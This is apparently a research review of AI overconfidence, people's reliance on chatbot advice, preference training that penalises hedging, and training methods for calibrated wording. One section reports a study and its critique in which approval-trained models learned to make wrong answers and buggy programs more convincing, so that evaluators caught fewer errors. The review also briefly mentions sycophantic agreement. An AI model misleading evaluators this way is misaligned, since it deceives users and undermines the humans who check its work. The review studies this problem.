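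People opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. This figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answer was the one that many people would have given anyway. The random assignment allows a better estimate. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles, and people consulted it on 52.8% of them. If an unopened chat made no difference, then

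14.3 / 0.528 ≈ 27,

so the wrong advice cost about 27 right answers for every 100 puzzles on which people opened the chat. That is still a large effect, but it is about a third of what the 79.8% suggests.

Shaw and Nave also did not directly observe whether people scrutinized the chatbot's answers. Across the three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong gave its answer in 73.2% of cases, which Shaw and Nave classified as surrender. Someone who worked through the rationale and found it convincing would count the same as someone who copied the answer without reading the rationale. People can check the answers to these puzzles by doing the sums themselves, so a record of their working would have helped show who checked.

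In the second experiment, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy, but people who opened the chat followed wrong advice about as often as those with unlimited time (72.3% and 74.6%). In the third, the researchers gave some people 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they were correct. These people rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, and followed right advice slightly more often. Pay and feedback together made people more selective, whereas in an earlier experiment, warnings about an overconfident AI had made them reject good advice too.

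Pay had less effect in the film experiments, perhaps because it came without feedback or because people can't use reasoning to work out a film detail such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. Shaw and Nave varied pay and feedback together, so their result can't show which one mattered.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, and those who enjoyed effortful thinking were less affected by it. Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern with their persuasive assistants. Of the traits on their susceptibility questionnaire, low enjoyment of effortful thinking was most clearly linked to being persuaded.

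Shaw said in an interview for *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026) that surrender can be adaptive, since it improves accuracy when the AI is right. He also warned that showing people an AI's answer is different from letting them decide whether to consult a live AI. The difference seems small for "I don't know" responses, at least, because Marcoccia and colleagues found that these fell steeply in both cases.

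### Separating availability from wording

The main experiments bear on the two explanations in different ways.

| Experiment | Wording of the AI's answers | Group without AI | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cities game | Hedged, plain and certain | No | Reliance |
| Film details | Plain | Yes | "I don't know", accuracy, confidence |
| Puzzles | Confident | Yes | Chat use, following advice, accuracy |
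| Silent agents | None | No | Perceived confidence, advice-taking |
| Medical search | Hedged and plain | Yes | Agreement, accuracy, clicks, reported searches |

Players in the capital cities game had a reply from Marvin in every case, so availability can't explain the gap between hedges and plain statements, which depends on a difference in wording. The illusion of AI confidence occurs with no wording at all. The film and puzzle results occurred with plain or confident answers, so they could come from the wording, from availability or from both.

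The medical search experiment comes closest to separating the effect of having an answer from the effect of its wording. The gap in reported web searches between people without an AI and people who saw only unhedged answers was 74 points. It was still about 59 points when the answer had a first-person hedge. This suggests that having an answer matters far more than its wording, although people without an AI were searching for an answer rather than checking one.

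A better experiment would give one group a wrong AI answer with a hedge, a second group the same answer stated plainly, and a third group no AI answer. Everyone would first write down their own answer, so that people without the AI would also have something to check. However, committing to an answer makes people less open to advice than chatbot users usually are. The researchers would then log searches and link clicks, as *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* did, and let people finish with "I don't know".

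If people search less mainly because an answer is available, both AI groups should search much less than the group without AI, and by similar amounts. If wording is the main reason, people who see the hedge should search almost as often as people without AI. In the medical experiment, people reported searching for 19% of questions in the group that never saw hedges, and for 34% of questions whose answers had a first-person hedge. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, researchers would need about 135 people per group if each answered one question. For a difference half as large, they would need about 490.

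The wrong answers should also appear among mostly right ones. People would then have good reason to trust the AI, as they do in ordinary use, and the experiment could measure whether a hedge gets them to check the few that are wrong.

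## How training on human approval favours confident wording

Players of the capital cities game read plain statements as confident, so a chatbot that drops its hedges will sound sure of itself even if it never says so. One reason chatbots drop them is preference training, which adjusts a model towards the answers that human raters prefer. (Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.)

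### From paired answers to a trained model

Developers start with a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and usually train it first on examples of good answers. Raters then see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. Finally, they adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. A common shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the chatbot on the raters' choices without a reward model.

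The scores are meant to predict what raters would choose. In the standard version,

chance that raters choose A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Suppose a rater compares "The museum opens on Mondays" with "I'm not sure, but I think the museum opens on Mondays". If the museum does open on Mondays, the rater has good reason to pick the first answer, which is shorter and just as correct. If it is closed, the hedged answer is better, because it gives the visitor a reason to check. But a rater who hasn't looked up the hours doesn't know that the museum is closed, so to them the hedge just makes the answer less useful.

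The last step can turn a mild dislike of hedges into a strong habit of avoiding them. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for drifting away from its earlier behaviour, and a number β sets the size of the penalty. If training finds the best trade-off between score and penalty, then for two wordings of the same answer

new odds of hedging = old odds × e^(−score gap / β).

If raters pick the plain wording in 55 of 100 comparisons, the score gap is ln(55/45), or about 0.2. A chatbot that used to hedge half its answers would hedge about 12% of them with β at 0.1, and about 2% with β at 0.05. Real training rarely reaches these theoretical levels, but it also reduces hedging.

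### Raters' choices and one reward model's scores

Zhou and colleagues tested whether raters disliked hedges, using four sets of paired texts used to train an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Claims of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%, against 2.72%), so raters did not favour certainty. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with a claim of certainty.

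These differences are small, and the texts also differed in other ways, so raters may have rejected some hedged answers because they were worse. One of the four sets was synthetic and may be weak evidence about human raters. Still, even a small dislike of hedging could greatly reduce it after training. If "9% less often" means that raters chose 91 hedged answers for every 100 unhedged ones, the formula with β at 0.05 would cut hedging from half of all answers to about 13%.

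The researchers also tested the reward model on questions about capital cities. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, claims of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. By the first formula, the gap between plain statements and hedges corresponds to preferring the plain wording 99.7% of the time, a far more lopsided preference than the raters showed. This may be partly because the reward model was scoring fragments, which stopped at phrases such as "I think it's" before naming a city.

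Zhou and colleagues then compared GPT-3 and Llama 2 models available in 2023, from before and after preference training. The base models hedged more often than they claimed certainty, and the models with preference training did the reverse. Most of the prompts asked the models to express their confidence, which discouraged plain statements. Claims of certainty scored higher than hedges, so training could favour them even though raters did not prefer them to plain statements.

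### Newer reward models

Newer reward models also penalise hedging. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the OpenAssistant one, on complete answers to maths, knowledge and reasoning questions. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers and left the others plain. A reward model should score a right answer above any wrong one even when the right answer is hedged, but hedging lowered the share of comparisons with wrong answers that the right answer won by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

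One of the five, Skywork-Llama-8B, led a public ranking of reward models at the time. It scored right answers above wrong ones about 73% of the time when both were stated plainly, but only about 46% of the time when the right answer was hedged. Training a chatbot on those scores would often reward a plainly stated wrong answer more than a hedged right one.

The OpenAssistant model had the smallest penalty, at 9.4 points. When it distinguished the right answer from the wrong one, it scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged version 64% to 79% of the time, depending on the question set. This supports the suspicion that the fragments exaggerated its bias. On maths, the four newer models scored the plain version higher at least 99% of the time, whether or not they identified the right answer.

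Reward models do not always favour confident wording. On one set of factual questions, a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI scored hedged wrong answers above unhedged wrong ones 63% of the time. Developers can also change what reward models favour. The OpenAssistant model strongly favoured long answers, while newer models, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, tended to score long answers lower. With the Allen Institute's model, making a correct maths answer wordier cut its win rate from 81% to 56%.

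Reward models can also mispredict what people prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that they favoured jargon and vague statements much more than human judges did. Some overconfident wording may therefore come from errors in predicting raters' choices rather than from the choices themselves.

### How much of the overconfidence comes from training

Fein and colleagues did not test whether chatbots pick up the bias from these reward models. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) gives more direct evidence, although it studied confidence scores rather than hedges. It found that reward models favoured high stated confidence whatever the quality of the answer, and that models trained with them overstated their confidence. Changing how the reward treated stated confidence narrowed the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so the reward probably causes some of the overconfidence.

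Training can also distort a model's internal confidence. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, put 22,267 factual questions to five base models and to the versions their developers had trained further. They measured confidence as the average probability a model assigned to the tokens of its answer. Wrong answers with at least 95% confidence were 10 to 35 times as common in the further-trained versions.

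Those multiples are partly due to trained models giving more high-probability answers of every kind. A fairer measure is the share of high-probability answers that were wrong, which can be calculated from the paper's counts. For Qwen3-8B, this share rose from 50 of 1,935 (2.6%) to 1,768 of 6,908 (26%). For the other four models, it rose from 2.6–3.9% to 10–25%. The base models were also helped by worked examples in their prompts, while the trained ones used a chat format. In a separate test of three models, the trained versions still made 4 to 14 times as many high-probability errors without the chat format.

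These are token probabilities, which readers never see. But they matter for wording because a chatbot that faithfully reported its internal confidence would still mislead readers if that confidence were wrong.

Preference training is only part of the cause. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) finds that phrases expressing confidence or doubt are unevenly spread across the text that base models learn from, and argues that models probably copy these patterns regardless of how uncertain they are. It also points to biases in the example answers that developers use before preference training.

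### Evaluators before and after training

A model can also gain raters' approval by making its wrong answers harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens by having people judge a model's answers from before and after preference training, without telling them which were which.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge the answer and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

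The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model built from judgements of similar arguments and once with a reward model built from general chatbot ratings. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming. Evaluators mostly tried a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest ones.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
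|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' error rate, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted, after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Rise in approval, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the answers barely became more accurate. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

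The evaluators put in as much effort as before, but their checks found fewer of the errors. They used the full three minutes in the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, against 540). For programs, the share of errors they found fell from about 70% to 52%.

Training on approval removes only the errors that people notice. Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were more consistent, their invented or selective evidence seemed more relevant, and their reasoning errors were subtler. Wrong programs also passed more of the evaluators' own tests, were harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious slips that evaluators looked for. In the experiments on visible reasoning, people spotted contradictions far more often than missing steps.

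Wen and colleagues' experiment shows that the same kind of training made answers more convincing. Confident wording may be one reason, but they did not count hedges, so the experiment doesn't show that confident wording fooled anyone.

### A flaw in the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reading task was close to impossible for the model. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to roughly a tenth of that during training. GPT-4o rated 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passage, so it could score how plausible an argument sounded but not whether it was true.

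The critics repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it stayed at about 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. Access to the full passage therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, but not all of the difference from the original result.

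This is strong evidence against treating the reading result as typical of preference training. Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had deliberately limited the information, because real evaluators also work with limited information. But their paper doesn't mention this, and few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it cannot answer.

In their critique, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the remaining 28% of wrong answers had become more convincing. They examined the programming task only briefly. In that task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. These faults may have inflated the programming result, but they cast less doubt on it than the critique casts on the reading result.

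The flaw also shows more clearly how training can make answers more persuasive even when the person or model assigning the reward cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. A rater who compares two answers about Monday's opening hours without looking up the hours is in much the same position as a reward model without the passage. How far the result applies to real chatbots depends on how often raters are in that position.

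### When approval is also the safeguard

Human evaluators' approval guides which answers training favours, and the evaluators are also supposed to stop the bad answers that remain. If they tend to miss a certain kind of error, training does not penalise it, and the same people are then likely to miss it again when they act as the safeguard. Adding more evaluators with the same habits would help little.

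The developer may not notice either. On the programming task, a developer who tracked only approval would have seen a gain of 14 points and concluded that the model was improving. The model made almost no gain on the benchmark's full set of tests, which averages 34 per problem. A safeguard can reveal the problem only if it uses information that did not shape the reward.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. They distinguish user feedback from the judgements of paid raters, who can have time and instructions to check answers. A user who gives a thumbs-up to an answer about a museum's opening days, for example, usually hasn't yet gone there to find out whether it is right.

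### Raters who know the answer

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test, its accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled evaluators far less. On the reading task, evaluators often found the explanations unconvincing and marked themselves unsure, because training had not rewarded the model for persuading them. Developers can train models this way for maths and code, where a program can check the result, but it is harder for advice or open-ended writing.

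*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that time pressure can make raters rely on superficial features, and that forcing them to choose hides their uncertainty. It recommends letting them answer "unsure".

Some developers of training methods now explicitly ask for honesty. Under the scoring instructions in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), raters judge whether an answer's confidence matches its correctness, and they treat an answer with no hedge as confident. On a similar scale in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), a confident, entirely wrong answer gets the lowest score, 1 out of 5. The same answer with a hedge gets 2, and "I don't know" gets 3. To use such a scale, the rater has to know whether the answer is right.

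Even perfectly informed raters could train a chatbot to hedge too little. If they prefer plain wording for right answers as strongly as they prefer hedged wording for wrong ones, the chatbot scores best by hedging only when it is more likely to be wrong than right. It would still word an answer plainly at a 40% chance of error, whereas the museum visitor would want a warning once the chance of error reached 3.7%. For the chatbot to hedge at that level, raters would have to prefer hedged wording for wrong answers 26 times as strongly as they prefer plain wording for right ones.

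Developers sometimes have good reason to penalise hedges. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, a model could score well with the automatic judge by hedging everything. The method therefore allows hedges in proportion to the description's length and cuts the reward by about 10% for each extra one.

### Where current models stand

Sadi and colleagues found that recent open models seldom hedge their wrong answers and seldom claim certainty. This would fit with raters marking down hedges but not particularly favouring claims of certainty, although it doesn't prove that raters were the cause.

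Results from open models may not carry over to the leading commercial ones, whose makers seldom publish their reward models or rating data. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) found that in four open training pipelines, training after the base model made models more likely to agree with an opinion the user had stated. The largest increase came at the DPO step of one pipeline, where the effect rose from 19 to 42. None of these models resisted a leading "right?" at the end of a question, but recent frontier models did. The paper says this difference would be consistent with a training step that the open pipelines lack. If training can reduce this kind of agreement, it may also be able to reduce overconfident wording.

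Even without a penalty on hedges, models would still have trouble choosing the right words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models, most of them small but including OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Each was given the output of a simulated forecast and asked to describe it with phrases from a fixed list, such as "very likely" or "somewhat uncertain". The models usually chose the same phrase for the same forecast, but their phrases did not reliably follow the order of the numbers, especially when describing how certain the forecast was. Supplying the exact figures did not fix this. The task involved neither the models' own uncertainty nor a human rater's approval, so the difficulty was in matching words to numbers.

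## Training models to word answers as firmly as they deserve: methods and the dispute over them

If chatbots sound sure partly because raters dislike hedges, developers could reward something other than raters' approval. Several research groups have trained models to express more confidence when they are likely to be right and less when they are not. Most use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely.

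### A reward for honest confidence

Models that reason before answering are often trained with a reward of one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong one. Because wrong guesses lose no points, a model with a 5% chance of being right averages 0.05 points by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know". Sounding more or less sure does not change the reward.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for misplaced confidence. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one loses q². They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

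p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p).

On the right-hand side, q appears only in the middle term. That term is zero when q = p, so the model earns the most by stating its real chance of being right. The right-hand side is then p − p(1 − p), or p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Suppose the probability p that an answer is correct is 0.6. Stating a confidence of 0.9 earns an expected score of 0.6 − 0.09 − 0.24 = 0.27, while stating 0.6 earns 0.36. Stating 0.3 also earns 0.27, so understating confidence lowers the expected score as much as overstating it by the same amount.

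The penalty works only if the model also earns a point for being right. Without that point, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence and lose nothing, whereas an honest 60% answer would lose 0.24 on average. Damani and colleagues prove that even with that point, a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, can still favor wrong answers. An honest 60% answer would average 0.60 − 0.67, or −0.07, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score zero.

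The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed a paragraph the model needed from many of these questions. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, maths and common sense.

| | Reward for correctness alone | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
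| Similar questions: right answers | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Similar questions: calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Similar questions: discrimination (AUC) | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Other questions: right answers | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Other questions: calibration error | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Other questions: discrimination (AUC) | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The model in the first column was wrong on 37% of the similar questions and had a calibration error of 0.37, as expected if it reported almost 100% confidence every time. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on similar questions but lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar questions, a large calibration error remained, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

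RLCR also made the output longer, at 249 tokens on average instead of 92, because the model discussed its doubts before stating a number. When the researchers told it to skip the discussion, it used 113 tokens and its calibration error rose only to 0.09. Asking the other model to discuss its doubts barely helped, leaving its calibration error at 0.34, so most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward.

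These averages hide how little the reward pushes the model to get its highest confidence levels right, which are the levels at which people stop checking. The museum visitor should skip the two-minute check only if the answer is at least 96.3% likely to be right. If the real chance is 95% and the model states 99%, the visitor skips a worthwhile check, but the model loses only 0.0016 points. If the real chance is 60% and the model states 50%, it loses 0.01 points, about six times as much, although the visitor would check in either case.

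A single answer with a confidence figure also leaves out the alternatives. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) extended RLCR so that a model lists several answers with a confidence for each, such as tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. On a set of medical cases with more than one acceptable diagnosis, its lists of three contained 0.77 acceptable diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 when a model trained on single answers tried three times. But the first diagnosis on the list was acceptable only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. The list would therefore help someone who follows up every suggestion, but someone who reads only the first would do better with the single-answer model.

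### Rewarding "I don't know"

A developer can also reward a model for declining to answer. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave one point for success, zero for an error and c points, between zero and one, for a safe fallback such as "I don't know". If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average, so it beats declining only when p is above c. To suit the museum visitor, c would have to be about 0.96.

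In practice, this reward often fails. Training works by comparing a model's attempts at the same problem, and a model that has begun to decline almost every time leaves few real attempts to compare. In several of the tests by Arora and colleagues, models ended up declining everything. Their remedy, GracefulRL, maximises

(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(1 − chance of error).

The first logarithm falls steeply as success becomes rare, which keeps pushing the model back towards trying.

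On problems from a school mathematics contest, the most cautious setting (c = 0.8) cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by 3.1 points. The success rate had been at most 20.9%, so the model lost about one in seven of the problems it used to solve. At this setting, it answered at most 27% of the problems and declined the rest. GracefulRL also solved more problems at a given error rate than an RLCR model that withheld its low-confidence answers.

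The researchers trained one model to follow five levels of caution, from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". This could suit chatbots, because errors matter more to some users than to others. Somebody planning a day trip could ask for more caution than somebody settling a bet.

Whether declining is better than hedging is disputed. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, object that a refusal gives the user no plausible claims to work with. A visitor who hears "I'm not sure, but I think it opens on Mondays" has a claim to check. But in the medical search experiment, people without an AI searched the web far more often than people who saw a hedged answer. If "I don't know" leaves people in the same position as those without an AI, it may lead to more searching than any hedge, although some would presumably ask another chatbot instead.

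### Training against a simulated reader

RLCR bases its reward on the confidence number a model states, which can differ from what a reader takes from a paragraph of prose. Band and colleagues instead based the reward on what a reader would believe after reading the model's prose.

They began by having Llama 2, a small model from 2023, write many paragraphs on the same topic. A stronger model merged these into one paragraph that expressed more confidence in the claims that recurred more often. Llama 2 learned to imitate the merged paragraphs. In the second stage, it wrote new ones, and a program standing in for a reader used each paragraph to put probabilities on the possible answers to a related question. The reward was

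log(probability that the reader gave to the right answer).

If the reader gives the right answer 90%, the reward is −0.11. At 60% it is −0.51, and at 10% it is −2.30. A paragraph that confidently misleads the reader therefore gets a much lower reward than one that leaves the reader undecided. This reward is also stricter than RLCR's when the reader is nearly certain. On a question with two possible answers, leading the reader to 99% when 95% is right lowers the reward, on average, about twice as much as leading them to 50% when 60% is right.

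Human readers' forecasts were about as accurate with this model's paragraphs as with those of a version trained only to be factually correct, and they were better calibrated. The benefit carried over to science questions, tested with simulated readers, and to short biographies, which the model had not been trained to write. In a biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, it gave 75% confidence that he had worked for teams such as Ferrari and McLaren, and was "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland". Byrne is South African, so the model was right to mark his birthplace as doubtful, but a reader who assumed it was one of those two countries would still be wrong.

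Band and colleagues acknowledge that the model gained accuracy on biographies by making more claims that were correct but imprecise. As with the vaguer biographies that Do and Geyer tested, this imprecision makes a text more reliable but leaves less in it to check.

The researchers told their readers to ignore what they already knew and rely on the text, which was a sensible way to measure what the text conveyed. But the training rewards answers that produce sound beliefs in readers who cannot look anything up, so its effect on readers who can is unknown.

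### Matching the words to the model's own confidence

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), Liu, Caciularu and colleagues aimed for faithful wording, which matches the model's internal confidence whether or not that confidence is justified. They estimated this confidence by asking the model the same question several times and measuring how much its answers agreed.

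During training, the model attached a confidence figure to each sentence and earned more when the figure was close to its internal confidence. (Smaller rewards for accuracy and ordinary calibration kept it from drifting.) It also predicted what share of its figures would match. Responses that did better than average on matching then counted for more, by a factor of 1 + Z, where

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)².

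If a model predicts that 80% of its figures will match and 50% do, Z is 0.91, compared with 1 for a perfect prediction. The idea is that a model that learns to judge its own performance will also learn how to improve it.

The method raised Llama 3.1's average faithfulness score from 0.60 to 0.84 across ten sets of questions, where 1 means perfectly faithful. The same training without the self-prediction raised it to 0.77. A model from the Qwen family scored 0.54 before training, 0.83 with the method and 0.51 with the training that left out self-prediction. Two much larger models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.61 and 0.70 when the researchers prompted them to hedge faithfully.

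A second model then turned the figures into hedges suited to the audience, with almost no loss of faithfulness. Because a separate model handles the wording, a developer can change the style without repeating the training. Human judges preferred these hedges to those of an earlier method at least 95% of the time for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit. The judges did not compare the hedges with plain statements, so the result doesn't show whether users would welcome hedges at all.

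Wording can be faithful to a model's internal confidence and still be wrong. Suppose a chatbot has learned from an outdated page that the museum opens on Mondays, when it is now closed that day. The chatbot gives the same answer all 20 times it is asked, so its internal confidence is close to 100%, and "I'm certain it opens on Mondays" is faithful wording.

After training, Llama 3.1's wording matched its internal confidence well, with a faithfulness score of 0.84, but only 41% of its answers were right. Liu and colleagues also measured the average squared difference between the model's internal confidence and the outcome. Llama scored 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always putting its confidence at 50%. Qwen did somewhat better, at 0.19. The researchers warn that improved faithfulness and self-assessment are "not substitutes for verification".

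### Rewriting the answer afterwards

Another method edits a model's answers without changing the model. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) first estimate how confident an answer sounds to different readers. They record a spread of interpretations instead of a single number because one reader may take "probably" to mean 60% and another 85%.

Next, they compare how confident a sample of answers sounded with how often those answers were right, and fit a correction curve. If answers that sound 90% sure are right only 60% of the time, the curve maps 90% to 60%. The program then searches a list of hedges for phrases that readers would take to mean about 60%, with a similar spread of interpretations, and a language model rewrites the answer to include one.

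This cut calibration error by 38% to 59% when the curve came from the same set of questions, and by 12% to 62% when it came from a different set. Yeh and colleagues also report gains in "faithfulness", by which they mean how little the truth would surprise a reader, not how well the wording matches the model's internal confidence. But no people read the rewritten answers. The readers were three small language models, which the researchers had compared with human ratings of hedges.

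The curve, like any steadily rising correction, improves calibration but doesn't change discrimination. Improving discrimination requires a better signal than the answer's original wording. Yeh and colleagues got their best results from the agreement among 20 answers to the same question, which multiplies the computation needed for each reply.

### The argument for training tone

The case for using such methods in everyday chatbots rests on three premises:

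1. Readers use wording to decide which answers to check.
2. Models can tell, better than chance, when they are likely to be wrong.
3. Training can make their wording carry that information without excessive cost.

If all three are true, better wording would steer people's limited checking towards the answers that need it.

Wording clearly affects which answers people accept, as the capital cities game showed. The evidence that it affects what people check is weaker, because checking increased at most modestly after hedged answers in the medical search experiment and the recorded conversations.

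Trained wording could guide people better than the random hedges in the medical experiment, since players of the capital cities game learned to follow accurate hedges. But those players got feedback that chatbot users seldom get. None of the training studies recorded whether people looked anything up, so the link between better wording and better checking is still a guess.

### How well models can tell when they are wrong

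Models evidently have information about their own errors that their wording leaves out. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) used a program trained on human ratings to score how confident each answer sounded. On a set of hard factual questions, the ordinary wording of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had an AUC of 0.47, which is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The AUC rose to 0.56 when the researchers asked the model to hedge if uncertain, and to 0.73 when they asked it to state its confidence as a number.

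To judge whether an AUC of 0.69, which RLCR achieved on familiar questions, is enough to be useful, suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right. Assume that its confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width. If it hedges the least confident fifth of its right answers and every wrong answer below the same confidence level, it will hedge 180 right answers and about 44 of the 100 wrong ones.

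The other 56 errors would be among the 776 unhedged answers, an error rate of about 7%. For a museum visitor, a two-minute check is worthwhile once the error rate reaches 3.7%, so the visitor should check the unhedged answers too, and the hedges save no time. If checking takes a ten-minute search, the threshold is 18.5%. Without hedges, the overall error rate of 10% would be too low to justify checking any answer. The hedged answers have an error rate of about 20%, so they are barely worth checking, and the visitor can skip the rest.

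Wording of this quality is therefore most useful when checking is fairly laborious compared with the harm a mistake would do. When a check is quick or the stakes are high, people should check confident answers too, unless the model's wording separates right answers from wrong ones much more reliably.

A model's internal activity may provide better signals of its uncertainty. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) describe a maths question on which a small model's repeated answers agreed on a wrong result, although its internal activity resembled that of an uncertain model. Liu and colleagues measured confidence by agreement among answers, which would miss this error, but a probe that reads the model's internal activity might catch it. Such a probe does not help when a model has learned something false and its internal activity shows no conflict.

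### What the training costs

The direct drawbacks of these methods look tolerable. RLCR left accuracy roughly unchanged, and most of the length it adds is optional, although GracefulRL's most cautious setting and the lists of diagnoses have larger drawbacks.

These results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, except for some of the models whose answers Yeh and colleagues edited. Larger models have more knowledge, but most of their makers also train them on human preferences. If a developer trained a model to express confidence honestly and then trained it on the choices of raters who dislike hedges, the later training could well undo the earlier. The order and weighting of the training stages may matter as much as the reward itself, but none of these studies tested that.

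Honest wording may also leave readers worse off, because Vodrahalli and colleagues found a benefit in exaggerating an accurate AI's confidence. This matters little when people can check the answers.

### One phrase, many readers

Wording that conveys the right level of confidence to one reader can mislead another. Tao and colleagues encountered this problem when they paid people to rate how confident 10,000 hedged sentences sounded, with five ratings for each. They kept only ratings close to the average given by workers who had reliably followed the instructions. About a quarter of the ratings survived, and only 1,622 sentences kept three or more. Some of the discarded ratings were careless, such as a score of 100 for a refusal to answer. Others may have come from people who read the phrase differently, and a model trained on the remaining ratings would learn to write for readers who agree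 with one another.

Numbers avoid part of this problem, since "about 70%" leaves less room for interpretation than "I think". But a figure can suggest more precision than a model has, and many people find it odd in conversation. The method of Yeh and colleagues accounts for differences between readers, but it reproduces the original spread of interpretations instead of selecting phrases that people agree on. Using only the hedges on the list that readers interpret similarly would be a simple improvement.

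Another reply is that the separate rewriting stage Liu and colleagues use could turn the same confidence figures into different phrases for a Japanese reader and a German one, or for a doctor and a patient. Someone would first have to measure how each group reads the phrases.

### Hedges that nobody notices or nobody wants

A model trained only to hedge more would open every reply with "I may be wrong, but", and readers would soon ignore the warning. The methods above are meant to prevent this, and RLCR penalises needless doubt as heavily as false certainty. But how selectively a model can hedge is still limited by how well it can predict its own errors.

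Hedging particular claims is a better use of that sense than hedging whole answers. Asked about a visit, a chatbot could reply, "The museum is next to the station and has a café. I'm less sure that it opens on Mondays; its visitor page lists the hours." The hedge applies to the one detail that could ruin the trip, and it corrects p in the rule for when a check is worthwhile. The pointer to the visitor page makes the check easier, which lowers c. The recorded conversations are loosely consistent with this approach, since a suggestion to check was more strongly associated with requests for support than a hedge was.

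Band and colleagues showed that a model can learn to vary its confidence from one claim to the next. Teaching a model to identify what might be wrong appears harder. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on maths, its discussions of its doubts stayed generic and seldom referred to particular steps. Extra training on 500 worked examples improved these discussions, but the model then got 43.8% of other kinds of questions right, compared with 50.9% without the examples.

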